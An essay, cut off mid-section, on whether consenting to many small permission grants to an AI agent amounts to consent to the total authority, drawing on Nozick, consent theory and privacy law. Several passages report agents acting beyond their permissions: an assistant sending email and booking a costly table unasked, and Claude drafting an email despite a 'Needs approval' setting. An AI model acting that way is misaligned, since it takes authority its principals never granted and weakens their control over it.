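# Consent to the total authority people hand to AI in small steps

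## How small grants of authority to AI add up

An AI agent is a system that connects a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to ordinary software so that it can carry out tasks as well as write about them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that call and run external tools. These tools might include a calendar, a mailbox or a payment service. Someone has to allow the agent to use each tool, and people often grant these permissions gradually. For example, a user might let the agent read a calendar in March, answer a few messages in May and pay a phone bill in August. Each permission is minor, but together they can move much of a person's or an organization's decision-making to the agent, and it is not obvious that someone who agreed to each permission has agreed to the total.

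### Ana's eight grants

Consider an invented example. Ana is a self-employed translator who makes about 100 work decisions a week. Over one year she lets an AI agent take over eight kinds of them, in this order:

| Grant | What the agent may do | Decisions a week | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Accept or decline meetings | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Choose which emails Ana sees | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | Answer routine email | 12 | 30 |
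| 4 | Pay bills under $50 | 5 | 35 |
| 5 | Renew or cancel subscriptions | 4 | 39 |
| 6 | Quote prices for jobs under $500 | 8 | 47 |
| 7 | Accept those jobs | 7 | 54 |
| 8 | Choose subcontractors | 10 | 64 |

No single grant moves more than 12 of Ana's 100 decisions to the agent, but by the end of the year the agent makes 64 of them. Grant 7, which moves only seven decisions, takes it past half. Ana is asked about small jobs that day, and nobody ever asks her whether software should make most of her working decisions.

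The count is crude because it treats declining a meeting and choosing a subcontractor as equal, and it doesn't measure how much authority real users hand over, which is a separate, empirical question. It also misses what the grants allow in combination. Suppose a client wants a birth certificate translated. The agent quotes $90 under grant 6 and accepts the job under grant 7. Under grant 8 it picks a subcontractor who charges $45 and sends the translation straight to the client, and under grant 4 it pays the subcontractor's bill. The agent has now run a small job from quote to payment. No single grant allows that, and if Ana withdrew any one of the four, she would have to step in somewhere. As things stand, she may never learn that the client exists, because grant 2 lets the agent decide which emails she sees.

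The dollar limits help less than they seem to because each applies to a single bill or job. With a $50 limit per bill, five bills a week can come to almost $250, or about $13,000 a year. Seven jobs a week at just under $500 each commit Ana to nearly $3,500 of work.

Ana also could not easily have checked the combinations. Eight grants form 247 different sets of two or more, and each further grant roughly doubles the number. Most of these sets, such as meetings plus subscriptions, do nothing interesting. But when Ana considered grant 8, she was thinking about subcontractors and hardly about the 127 sets it would form with the seven earlier grants.

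Ana's choices are ordinary for late 2026. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says that personal agents "access your email, order stuff and pay your bills", and explains why he does not yet trust them to. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a product announcement from December 2026, describes "dots" as assistants that can take on "ongoing responsibilities".

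Something close to Ana's combination has already happened to a real person. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells a Business Insider story about Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company. Mac gave a personal "CFO" agent read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". He had also connected one of his agents to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service, and all his agents shared the same connections. On its first monthly run, the CFO agent posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses to a company channel called "Exec-team".

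This was partly a plain mistake, since the agent picked the wrong destination. But it could share bank data with colleagues only because it had both read-only access to the bank and a connection to Slack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the problem in its simplest form, where an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, and no rule forbids either action alone. Privacy lawyers use the term "aggregation" for the equivalent effect in personal data.

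### Principals, grants and accumulated authority

The principal is the person or organization, such as Ana, that gives an AI authority to act or decide for it. Computer security uses the word more broadly, and Surapani and colleagues count the agent itself and any sub-agents it calls on as principals. But they also treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority, to whom every later action should trace back. The narrower meaning suits a question about consent, which concerns the people who can give it.

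A grant is one act of giving an AI permission to do or decide something. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorization for agents, treats delegation as a contractual relation between a human and an agent, and distinguishes delegation that holds only under some condition from delegation that holds only for a certain time. Several of Ana's grants carry a condition, such as the $50 limit, but none has an end date.

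All eight are therefore standing permissions, which remain in force for later tasks without a fresh request. Software makers openly let users choose whether to grant permission once or on a standing basis. Android Developers' *Manage agent permissions* describes a coding tool in which a programmer can click "Allow" for a one-time task or "Always allow" for a workflow that she trusts and repeats. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "Always ask" among the settings for connected apps, along with a looser option, "Allow read actions", which lets ChatGPT read from the app without asking.

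There is a good case for standing permissions, which explains how a sensible person ends up with eight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would let agents hold them by default for routine tasks where little is at stake and mistakes are easy to undo. For high-stakes work, such as healthcare, it would limit permission to the immediate task, with human approval where appropriate. Most of Ana's grants pass the low-stakes test individually. She can rebook a meeting, and a wrong $40 payment is a nuisance. But the test covers each task separately, and Ana ought to worry about the total authority she has granted. Tomašev and colleagues want organizations to write permission rules as code, partly to keep the combined effect of many individual grants within the system's safety rules. That would help a company with a security team more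 than a translator working alone. Even grants that together satisfy every safety rule can add up to more authority than she meant to give.

This total, called accumulated authority, is everything an AI may do or decide under a principal's live grants taken together. It includes authority the AI has never used, such as the authority to choose a subcontractor. For Ana, the total includes the 64 decisions and the power to run a small job alone, which is not on her list of grants.

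### What makes consent valid

Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise violate someone's rights, but only if the consent meets certain conditions. Medical ethics has worked these out in most detail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the standard ones: the person has the relevant information, chooses voluntarily and is competent to decide. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a competent person who chooses freely must also understand what she is authorizing. Consent needs a definite scope as well, because people consent to an act under some description, not to whatever the other party does next. Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) defines scope as the range of actions that someone permits by consenting, and argues that it depends on the evidence about how to interpret what the person expressed.

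Ana plausibly met these conditions for each of the eight requests. She is a competent adult, nobody pressed her, and she understood each request as it came. It is much less clear that she ever met them for the total authority, because she never saw a description of it.

Bioethicists usually object to carte blanche consent, in which a patient agrees in advance to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate, and prefer specific consent to particular decisions. Ana gave only specific consents, eight in all, and the agent still ended up with authority over most of her working week. So specific consent at each step, the usual protection against giving away too much authority, does not by itself limit the total.

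Even a single grant can have unclear limits, and when it does, the limits of eight together are less clear still. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, describes two complaints about an assistant named Instinct. It sent an email for the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without consulting her. Another investor, Jason Yeh, asked it to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel, who runs the AI governance organization EqualAI, argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send from it. Michael and Roesner found a milder case while testing Anthropic's Claude in mid-2026. They had set its email permission to "Needs approval", but it created a draft without asking them. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

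### Three ways authority grows

Authority adds up most plainly through new grants, as it did during Ana's year. Good experience seems to encourage them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, two interviewees said they became more willing to grant them as they got to know particular agents or models. Two interviews are thin evidence, and in the same study's survey, 58.9% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data. Ana is unusually trusting by that standard. But the survey cannot show whether people would keep to these limits after a year of good service, and the companies selling agents have reason to hope they wouldn't. When Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026)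 said the thing to watch was whether mainstream consumers would grant "progressively more access" to their data.

Authority also grows because old grants persist. Surapani and colleagues use the term authorization decay for permission that was right when someone gave it but has since become stale, excessive or ambiguous. For example, an agent may still have access after the task that required it is finished. Old access can also come back. Michael and Roesner found that new sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, start without earlier file permissions, but old sessions stay in the app's history and regain their permissions when the user reopens them. Persistence is easy to overlook because an old grant adds no new authority, but without it little would accumulate. If Ana's eight grants had come at even intervals over the year and each had lapsed after three months, only two would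 have been active at any time, and the agent would never have had authority over more than 24 of her decisions.

Finally, an old grant of authority can expand without any action by the principal when the agent gains tools or ability. Surapani and colleagues call gaining tools "tool-set drift", and they think that adding a tool should require fresh approval. For example, someone may approve an agent to read a calendar, and the agent may later gain access to email, files or payments. OpenAI's dots show how routine such additions are. OpenAI launched them in September 2026, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that by December 2 they could also sign in to websites through a password manager. On the same day, OpenAI extended Wallet, a feature for making purchases inside ChatGPT, to US subscribers on its Plus plan. This is a mild case because Wallet purchases still need the user's approval,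 but a person who set up a dot in the autumn now has one with more access.

Gains in ability are harder to spot because no new tool appears on any list. Grant 3, for example, lets the agent "answer routine email". In January it can manage thank-you notes and requests to reschedule meetings. By December the agent runs on a better model under the same permission, and it can negotiate a deadline or talk an angry client out of a refund. It's unclear whether that still counts as routine email. The wording of the grant hasn't changed and Ana never agreed to anything new, but when she agreed in January, she was probably picturing the thank-you notes.

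Someone has to approve a new grant of authority, but no one has to approve it again when it stays in force or when a new tool extends its reach. These two effects compound, because a new tool can extend a grant only if the grant is still in force. In March 2026, thirty experts met in Valencia to discuss the risks of AI agents. In the workshop's report, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) observe that existing mechanisms typically treat consent as a single event, and warn that consent without a clear scope can spread indefinitely. They also expect the shift toward agents to be gradual enough that people may not notice it until they have given up a good deal of autonomy. That is an expert forecast rather than a measurement, but it describes Ana's year fairly well.

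### Does agreeing to the parts mean agreeing to the total?

One view is that a competent adult who knowingly agreed to every step has agreed to where the steps lead. A second, which draws on privacy law, is that the combined authority makes possible things that no single grant does, and so needs separate consent. Others point out that each step can be reasonable given the one before, and the series can still end in an arrangement Ana would have refused at the start. Another view is that how Ana handed over authority matters less than whether she can still take it back, and that her consent lasts only as long as she can. The strictest view is that some decisions must stay with people, whatever they have agreed to.

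## The view that consent to every step covers the total

### Nozick's principle

The case for this view starts from a principle in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a philosophical defence of the minimal state: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." The principle is part of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls his historical entitlement doctrine, under which people justly hold whatever they acquired in the right way. Nozick contrasted this doctrine with "patterned" theories, which judge a distribution by its overall pattern, such as how equal it is.

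Nozick's example is Wilt Chamberlain, a star basketball player of the time. It starts with whichever distribution of money seems fairest, perhaps equal shares for everyone, called D1. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket to a home game, which fans drop into a separate box with his name on it. A million people attend over the season, so he earns $250,000 and has far more than anyone else. This new distribution is D2. Everyone was entitled to their money under D1, and the fans freely chose to spend some of it on watching Chamberlain, so Nozick saw no way for D2 to be unjust.

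Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023), a sympathetic restatement, argues that the example exposes an incoherence in patterned theories, because people entitled to their shares can upset the pattern just by spending them. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society* (2026) summarizes Nozick as arguing that a government could keep any pattern in place only by constantly interfering with people's freedom.

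The same argument applies to grants of authority as to ticket sales. Ana began the year with full authority over her own work, and nobody disputes that it was hers to give. She handed over eight pieces of it, each freely and in return for help she wanted. If every grant was legitimate, so is the result. Anyone who tells her that she hasn't really agreed to the agent's 64 decisions is overruling eight choices she made as a competent adult.

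It is also hard to say what Ana would be consenting to if she consented to the total as well as to each step. The agent quotes $90, accepts the job, picks a subcontractor and pays $45. Each of those acts falls under a grant, and there is no separate act of exercising the total. If none of the acts wrongs Ana, their sum shouldn't either. Judge David Sentelle argued in a surveillance case that any number of zero-value parts adds up to zero. And if Ana consented to the total of eight grants, she would have to consent again when she made a ninth, and again after each new grant.

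That is a strong argument, but Nozick's principle is about justice, not consent. A man who loses his savings in a fair bet has suffered no injustice. He agreed to the bet and its risks, but it would be odd to say that he agreed to be poor. So the principle shows at most that nobody has wronged Ana. Defenders of the view need a separate argument to show that she agreed to the total.

### From each part to all of them

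Write C(a) for "the person consents to a". The inference is then:

If C(a₁), C(a₂), … and C(aₙ), then C(a₁ and a₂ and … and aₙ).

On this view, consent is what logicians call closed under conjunction, meaning that anyone who consents to each of two things has consented to both together. Consent often seems to work this way. If Ana lends a neighbour her ladder and lets a cousin sleep in the spare room, she doesn't need to give a third permission for the combination, because neither favour changes what the other involves. Her grants of authority over meetings and subscriptions work the same way.

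In *Consent and Concepts*, the philosopher Hodges (2020) gives a simple case in which consent to each part is not consent to the whole. Martha might agree to hair dye and, separately, to face paint, but refuse the two together as too much. Medicine has more serious cases. Nitroglycerin treats chest pain and sildenafil (Viagra) treats impotence. Each is safe for a suitable patient, but together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A patient who agreed to take one in January and the other in June has not thereby agreed to the risk of combining them.

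Defenders of the view have a decent answer about Martha. They can say that if she said yes twice and never added "but not both", she permitted both, even if she wanted each only without the other. She may dislike the result, but she has no complaint against the person who did as she said. The answer works less well for the drugs. The June consent seems uninformed, because nobody told the patient how the new drug would act on someone already taking the old one.

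A defender can accept that diagnosis and repair the inference. Suppose the person consents to a₁, then to a₂ given a₁, then to a₃ given both, and so on. If each consent takes account of everything already in force, the last is consent to the whole. This is the best version of the view, and at first it seems to fit Ana, who knew about her earlier grants because she had made them.

But knowing that the grants exist is different from knowing what they do together, and Ana hardly thought about combinations when she made grant 8. By the standard that makes the June prescription uninformed, grant 8 was uninformed too. The repaired inference is sound, then, but it requires Ana to have understood the growing total at each step, and critics of the view say that this is what she lacked. (Understanding may not be enough either, if the puzzle of the self-torturer is right that sensible steps can lead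 somewhere nobody would choose.)

Hodges argues more generally that such inferences fail because consent, like preference, is relative to an alternative. "John prefers Thai food" is incomplete until someone says what he prefers it to, and "John consented to radiation" is incomplete in the same way. Suppose John's doctor offers painful radiation or no treatment, and he picks radiation. Later he learns that surgery would have worked as well and hurt far less. He consented to radiation rather than no treatment, but not to radiation rather than surgery.

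In each of her eight requests, Ana chose between having the agent do a task and continuing to do it herself. Nobody offered her a choice between an agent that can run a small job alone and one that has to stop and show her the client. So it can be true both that Ana agreed to this over doing the work herself and that she never agreed to it over an agent that has to stop.

Hodges accepts that a person may consent to something without knowing the content of her own consent, which some readers will find implausible. The account may also make it too easy for Ana to deny that she consented, since anyone who regrets an arrangement can usually think of an option that nobody offered. Hodges lets context determine which alternatives count and suggests, as a toy model, that consent covers a situation when the situation is close enough to what was agreed to, and closer to that than to any of the alternatives.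 Hiring a subcontractor for a client Ana knows is clearly close to what she pictured, but the model sets no threshold for deciding whether hiring one for a client she has never heard of, which is further away, is still close enough.

### What fixes the scope of a grant

If a person's words don't settle how far her consent reaches, something else must settle it. Dougherty's encyclopedia entry *Consent* (2021) lists what that is as an open question. *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, by the philosopher Elise Woodard, sorts the answers into three groups.

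On the mental-state view, consent covers an act if and only if the person intends to release someone from the duty not to do it. A communication view adds that the other party must interpret that intention correctly. Dougherty rejects both views and holds that when private intention and public meaning conflict, public meaning determines what the consent covers. Suppose a host tells a guest, "Please, bring your dog!", believing the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The host never intended to admit a Labrador, but the guest may surely bring it.

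*Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) sets out the three conditions of Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle. The person must have given consent and not withdrawn it. The reliable evidence available must sufficiently support the interpretation that she intended her consent to cover the act in question. The evidence the other party would have after making whatever checks they owed her must also sufficiently support that interpretation. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what is at stake.

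Suppose two versions of Ana click the same eight buttons. One plans from January to hand most of her business to software, while the other never thinks beyond the next request. On the mental-state view, only the first has consented to the total, even though nobody could tell from the record which was which. On Dougherty's view, their consent has the same scope if the evidence about them is the same.

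Eight grants in a row without complaint suggest that she is happy to hand over more, but she set dollar limits and never mentioned wanting jobs done without her knowledge. The third condition probably decides the matter. One message would settle what she wants: "Shall I handle small jobs from start to finish without telling you?" When checking is that easy and a person's clients are at stake, it is hard to argue that nobody owed her the question. Until someone asks, Dougherty's principle most likely leaves the combination outside her consent, even for the planner.

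Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, put more weight on the ordinary meaning of words. They argue that conventions of meaning help to fix what a person has agreed to, and that consent to an act doesn't extend to every way of doing it. Someone who lets visitors in to inspect the windows hasn't agreed to their coming back in the middle of the night. Similarly, hiring a subcontractor for an unknown client is one way of choosing subcontractors, and Ana may not have agreed to it. But people have had only a few years to settle what "always allow" means, much less time than they have had for "yes, you may come in", and a software company chose the words.

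Dougherty's critics accept that evidence matters but doubt that it determines what someone has consented to. Ichikawa describes a patient who agrees to a procedure in faltering English. Under the Due Diligence Principle, the patient's consent may not cover a biopsy until the doctor makes inquiries, even though the patient does nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa thinks checking can reveal whether there was consent but can't create it. In another case, a friend asks to use a man's back yard while he is away. He says yes, but a passing train drowns out his answer. Ichikawa holds that the friend has permission but also has a duty to ask again. If she doesn't, she is reckless about the owner's rights but doesn't violate them.

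Woodard raises a different problem. Dougherty holds that nobody can consent by accident, but that the scope of a person's consent is partly outside their control. Woodard sees no good explanation for this difference. Ana, oddly, would be unable to grant authority by accident but able to grant far more than she meant. Woodard adds that people who tie scope to intention can answer Dougherty's cases by saying that there was no consent, but that the other party is blameless for acting on the appearance of it.

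These replies separate the question of whether Ana consented to the whole small-job arrangement from the question of whether the company that runs the agent was at fault. On Ichikawa's approach, her grants might cover the whole arrangement even though the company was careless not to check. On the reply that Woodard describes, the Ana who drifted into the arrangement never consented to it, but the company may have done nothing blameworthy. A defender of the step-by-step view can therefore admit that someone should have asked Ana about the total without admitting that her consent fell short.

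None of the theories would be easy to apply. As Woodard objects, Dougherty's principle requires someone to weigh conventions, context, history, personality and stakes, and the two sides of a dispute will weigh them differently. Intention is simpler in theory, but only Ana knows directly what she intended, and after an expensive mistake she has a strong reason to remember her intention as narrow.

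### Consent on condition that the total stays small

Ana could try to avoid the dispute by attaching a condition to every grant, so that the agent may do the task provided that it makes no more than half of her decisions. *Conditional Consent* (Chadha 2021), which is mainly about English law on sexual consent, distinguishes two ways to do this. A person can limit the scope of her consent, giving up some claims against others and keeping the rest, or she can make the giving of consent itself conditional. In Chadha's example of the second way, Aliyah tells Beau that he may enter her apartment on Friday if he visits his mother on Wednesday. If he doesn't visit, she has given no consent at all.

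Limiting scope works only if the person has a claim against the combination. Chadha describes a "Conjunction Thesis", on which anyone with a claim against p also has a claim against p together with q, whatever q is. Some philosophers deny it because q may not be the person's business. For example, Beau's visits to his mother are arguably not Aliyah's business, even if she may keep him out of her apartment. Chadha takes no side, and Ana's case doesn't depend on the answer, because how much of her work an agent controls is plainly her business. So she seems to have a claim against the combination, separate from her claims against its parts. This weakens the earlier argument that she had nothing further to consent to.

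The condition is hard to write without creating a loop. Grant 7 would raise the agent's share from 47 decisions to 54. If the grant counts, the total is over half, so the condition fails and the grant doesn't count. But then the total is back at 47, so the condition holds and the grant counts. Chadha leaves open whether a person can make any proposition whatsoever a condition of her consent, and notes a similar, worrying case in which Aliyah's consent would depend on Beau believing that she doesn't consent. Ana can avoid the loop by working out what the total *would be* with the new grant included, and refusing the grant if that total is more than 50.

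It is also unclear what happens if Ana clicks "allow" on grant 7 anyway. All seven grants may lapse, including the harmless one for meetings, or only the newest may. Or she may have dropped the condition by clicking, which is how most people would read it. A condition can also fail without anyone noticing. Chadha discusses a man who breaches a condition without realizing it, and concludes that he lacked consent, whether or not he is to blame. Ana's agent could likewise work for months without valid consent while both sides thought everything was in order.

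Even a well-drafted limit of half would still allow the combination of grants that should worry Ana most. The grants for filtering email, paying bills, quoting prices, accepting jobs and choosing subcontractors cover 12, 5, 8, 7 and 10 decisions, or 42 in all. An agent with only those five grants could run small jobs for clients she never hears of and stay well under the limit.

If Ana never states the condition, it is doubtful that she has one. Dougherty once argued that deceiving someone about a "dealbreaker", a fact that would have changed their decision, invalidates their consent. Dougherty abandoned that view in the later book. Tilton and Ichikawa object that the view makes violations depend on idiosyncrasies nobody had mentioned. Ana's private wish to keep the total small would be such an idiosyncrasy unless her behaviour revealed it.

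### Cohen's reply and the libertarian answer

Ana can at least try to set conditions on her total, because she makes every grant herself. Chamberlain's fans have no such control, because if one of them stays home, Chamberlain still ends the season with $249,999.75. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977, reprinted in 1995), argues that Nozick moves too quickly from what each fan agreed to do to the result of all the payments. Nozick assumes that anyone willing to pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain is also willing for Chamberlain to have the money. But a fan could be glad to watch at that price and still prefer a world where no player collects a quarter of a million dollars.

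Cohen argues that a fan would care where the money goes because it can give its holder power over others. In a passage that *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) quotes, he says that one reason to limit what anyone may hold is to prevent "an unacceptable amount of power over others", and that the Chamberlain deal then "looks less harmless". That power also affects people who never bought a ticket. On Work's entry on *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, the book that reprints the essay, includes a related passage about workers. Most of them face "a structure generated by a history of market transactions" and must work for some person or group, though they keep all their natural rights.

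Cohen also considers a stricter version of Nozick's principle, in which voluntary dealings preserve justice only if everyone involved would still have agreed had they known the results. For Ana, the test is whether she would have made grant 8 if someone had shown her the whole small-job chain first. The planner would have, but the drifter might not have. Even if the drifter would have, that shows only what she would have agreed to, not what she did agree to.

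Libertarians reply that the fans knew enough, since they dropped their quarters into a box with Chamberlain's name on it and could see the crowd around them. Nozick adds that everyone else keeps the share they had under D1, and Essential Scholars argue that neither the fans who paid nor the people who stayed away end up worse off. The Cato Institute's *Capitalist Acts between Consenting Adults* states the general rule that wealth gained through voluntary transactions, without coercion or fraud, is blameless. The same essay warns against treating every fortune as blameless, because people acquire some in other ways.

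I think many readers will side with Cohen on consent, because the reply mostly defends the fans' right to pay and Chamberlain's right to keep the money.

 

Neither right determines what a fan agreed to by paying a quarter. The libertarian answer about power is stronger than it first looks, because any cap on Chamberlain's income would stop some fan from paying him even though both were willing.

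Ana's case differs from the fans' in ways that help each side. She made every grant herself and could have stopped at the sixth, so she can't complain, as a fan could, that other people's choices produced the total. But the libertarian answer also protects Chamberlain, who earned his $250,000 and loses something when the state takes part of it. *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* argues that even he may have no right to the money, because the fans' freedom to spend it doesn't give him a right to receive it. An AI agent has a much weaker claim than he does to keep what people hand it. Asking Ana whether she wants the agent to run small jobs alone takes nothing it has earned and leaves her free to say yes. The only interference is the demand on her time and patience, which would be small if the question were rare.

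## The view that the total needs its own consent, argued from privacy law

Websites, shops and phone apps ask people to share personal data many times a week, and most people say yes to most of the requests. Privacy lawyers have long argued about what people have consented to overall. One well-known view is that a person who agrees to each disclosure hasn't agreed to everything a company can learn by combining them. By the same argument, Ana's eight consents may all be valid and still not cover the combined authority, so somebody needed to ask her about that separately.

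### Solove's aggregation problem

The law professor Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, describes an "aggregation effect". People give different companies small pieces of data that are each fairly harmless. Combined, the pieces reveal much more about a person's habits and tastes, including things she never chose to share. One of Solove's examples is a study that predicted personality traits from Facebook likes.

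*The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) quotes a simpler example that Judge Douglas Ginsburg gave in a surveillance case. An observer learns little from seeing a woman visit a gynaecologist, but if she goes to a baby supply store a few weeks later, the observer can reasonably guess that she is pregnant.

An invented example illustrates how well two kinds of visit can predict pregnancy. Suppose 300 of 10,000 women are pregnant. Over two months, 60% of the pregnant women and 5% of the others see a gynaecologist, and 40% of the pregnant women and 3% of the others go to a baby store. Within each group, the two visits are independent.

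| What the observer sees | Pregnant women | Other women | Chance of pregnancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither record | 300 | 9,700 | 3% |
| Gynaecologist | 180 | 485 | 27% |
| Baby store | 120 | 291 | 29% |
| Both visits | 72 | 15 | 83% |

The woman is probably not pregnant if she made only one of the visits, but very probably is if she made both. (The observer would also be wrong about 15 women, which is a separate harm.) She can't take this into account when she lets an app record the first visit, because the second hasn't happened yet and a different company may record it. Solove adds that even privacy experts may be unable to predict what combined data will reveal when analyzed.

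Solove also cites the legal scholar Michael Froomkin, who thinks people suffer from "privacy myopia". They value each piece of data on its own, while the companies that build profiles value it as part of the whole. If data are worth more combined than apart, people will give away too much even when they care about privacy. Ana likewise judged grant 8 on its own, and on that basis it was well worth giving, but it also completed the agent's power to run a small job alone.

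Much privacy law nonetheless leaves the weighing to individuals. Solove (2012) calls this approach "privacy self-management" in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2013. The law gives people rights to decide what happens to their data, and their consent then makes almost any use of it legitimate. Solove accepts that regulation needs some self-management but argues that it can't achieve everything lawmakers expect of it.

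Part of the problem is that people face too many privacy decisions. Solove compares them to a student whose five or six professors each assign a reasonable evening's reading, and cites a study that estimated it would take a person 201 hours a year to read every relevant privacy notice. In a summary on the blog TeachPrivacy, Solove also argues that self-management treats privacy as a series of isolated transactions, when people need to assess the costs and benefits cumulatively. Making each decision more carefully doesn't help much, because no single decision is about the cumulative harm.

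Solove argues that a decision about one risk in one setting is little evidence of how much someone values privacy in general. In a German experiment, shoppers could buy a DVD from either of two otherwise identical stores. One charged a euro less but asked for their date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for their year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper store, though 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information. A sceptic might take such choices as proof that people don't much mind, but Solove sees no contradiction. Similarly, Ana's eight clicks on "allow" are evidence of what she thought about eight tasks, but only weak evidence of how much control over her business she is willing to lose.

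It is harder to say what should replace item-by-item choice. Solove's 2013 article argues that consent to the use of data often means little, but that a law overriding it takes away people's freedom to choose. By 2021 Solove was recommending that regulators focus on what happens to data after people hand it over. They could set terms for contracts that transfer data between companies, forbid some transfers, control later uses and require risk assessments. *Murky Consent* (Solove 2024) goes further and treats much of the consent in privacy law as a fiction. In the United States, for instance, a company can post a notice and treat customers as consenting if they keep doing business with it.

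Solove's argument supports the claim that consent to the parts isn't enough, but it also counts against having the agent ask Ana to consent to the total. If a person can't foresee what her data will reveal, a company doesn't improve her foresight by asking about all of it at once.

### The mosaic theory, from Maynard to Carpenter

In cases about police surveillance, American judges have had to decide whether harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for a search. Under the main test, police conduct a search when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

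Courts traditionally considered each step separately when deciding whether a search had occurred, which Kerr calls the sequential approach. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court considers the moving and the writing separately. If neither step is a search, the steps together are not a search either. The view that consent to every step covers the total has the same structure.

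Ginsburg's example comes from *United States v. Maynard* (2010), where a federal appeals court departed from that approach. Police suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, of running a cocaine ring. They attached a GPS device to the Jeep he drove and tracked it for 28 days, collecting more than 2,000 pages of location data. In an earlier case about a radio beeper, the Supreme Court had held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. Ginsburg accepted that strangers could see any one of Jones's journeys. But he found that the chance of a stranger observing the whole month of journeys was "essentially nil", and that together they revealed habits that no single journey did. The court held that the tracking, taken as a whole, was a search.

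Kerr named this reasoning the mosaic theory. *A Shattered Looking Glass* (Gray and Citron, 2013) defines it as the view that people can reasonably expect privacy in certain quantities of information even if they can't expect it in the individual parts.

Judge David Sentelle rejected the theory, arguing that any number of zero-value parts adds up to zero. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes him as saying that a person's reasonable expectation of privacy in movements on the highway is zero.

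The arithmetic is right, but whether it applies depends on what it means for a journey to be exposed to the public. If a particular stranger had an even chance of seeing Jones's car on any given day, independently of the other days, the chance of seeing it on all 28 days would be 1 in 2²⁸, or about one in 268 million. Ginsburg was reasoning about probabilities of this kind. Sentelle's argument works if a journey counts as exposed whenever anyone could lawfully have watched it, however unlikely that was. Each day's exposure is then legally certain, so exposure over all 28 days is certain too. The judges therefore disagreed about whether exposure should depend on what strangers could see or on what they were likely to see.

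Sentelle's argument is weaker against Ana because each of her grants moves some decisions to the agent, so none is worth zero and they add up. It is stronger when the parts really are zero, as when someone argues that no single act of the agent wrongs her.

The case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but the majority relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device and did not decide whether long-term tracking was itself a search. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought that long-term GPS monitoring was a search and short-term monitoring was not. Justice Sonia Sotomayor separately supported considering the combined record. Kerr counted five votes for some form of the mosaic theory.

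Kerr still thought courts should reject the mosaic theory. A judge who wants to add up police actions has to decide how long the surveillance must last, which methods count, and whether to combine the work of different officers and investigations. In Jones's case, investigators used the GPS device, watched him in person, put a camera at the nightclub's door and collected four months of location records from his phone company. A judge could treat the 28 days of GPS data as the mosaic, or all of this together. Kerr warned that the technology would be obsolete before courts settled such questions, and suggested that they instead rule that certain steps are always searches.

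Ana's total raises similar questions. It might begin with grant 1, or with grant 2, when there was first something to combine. It might include permissions she has given to another company's agent. If she withdraws a grant and restores it a month later, the count might restart or continue. The definition of accumulated authority settles some of these questions, but not how large the total must be before someone has to ask her about it.

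Some researchers have tried to find such a point for surveillance. In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*, Bellovin (2014) describes a paper he wrote with three colleagues that used machine learning to test whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, when a mosaic forms. Kerr criticized the paper. Even a good answer would have limited use for consent, because the point at which a computer can make accurate predictions about someone may not be the point at which she would object.

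In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court gave a rough indication of how much tracking counts as a search. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records showing roughly where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been. The Court held that this was a search because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search. Lower courts then disagreed about the mosaic theory. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) gives the example that tracking a car for three months might require a warrant when tracking it for three minutes would not.

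### Chatrie and the two-hour search

The Supreme Court returned to the shorter period in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. Police got a warrant requiring Google to search its location records for phones within 150 metres of the building. According to the Court, Google first supplied an hour of anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

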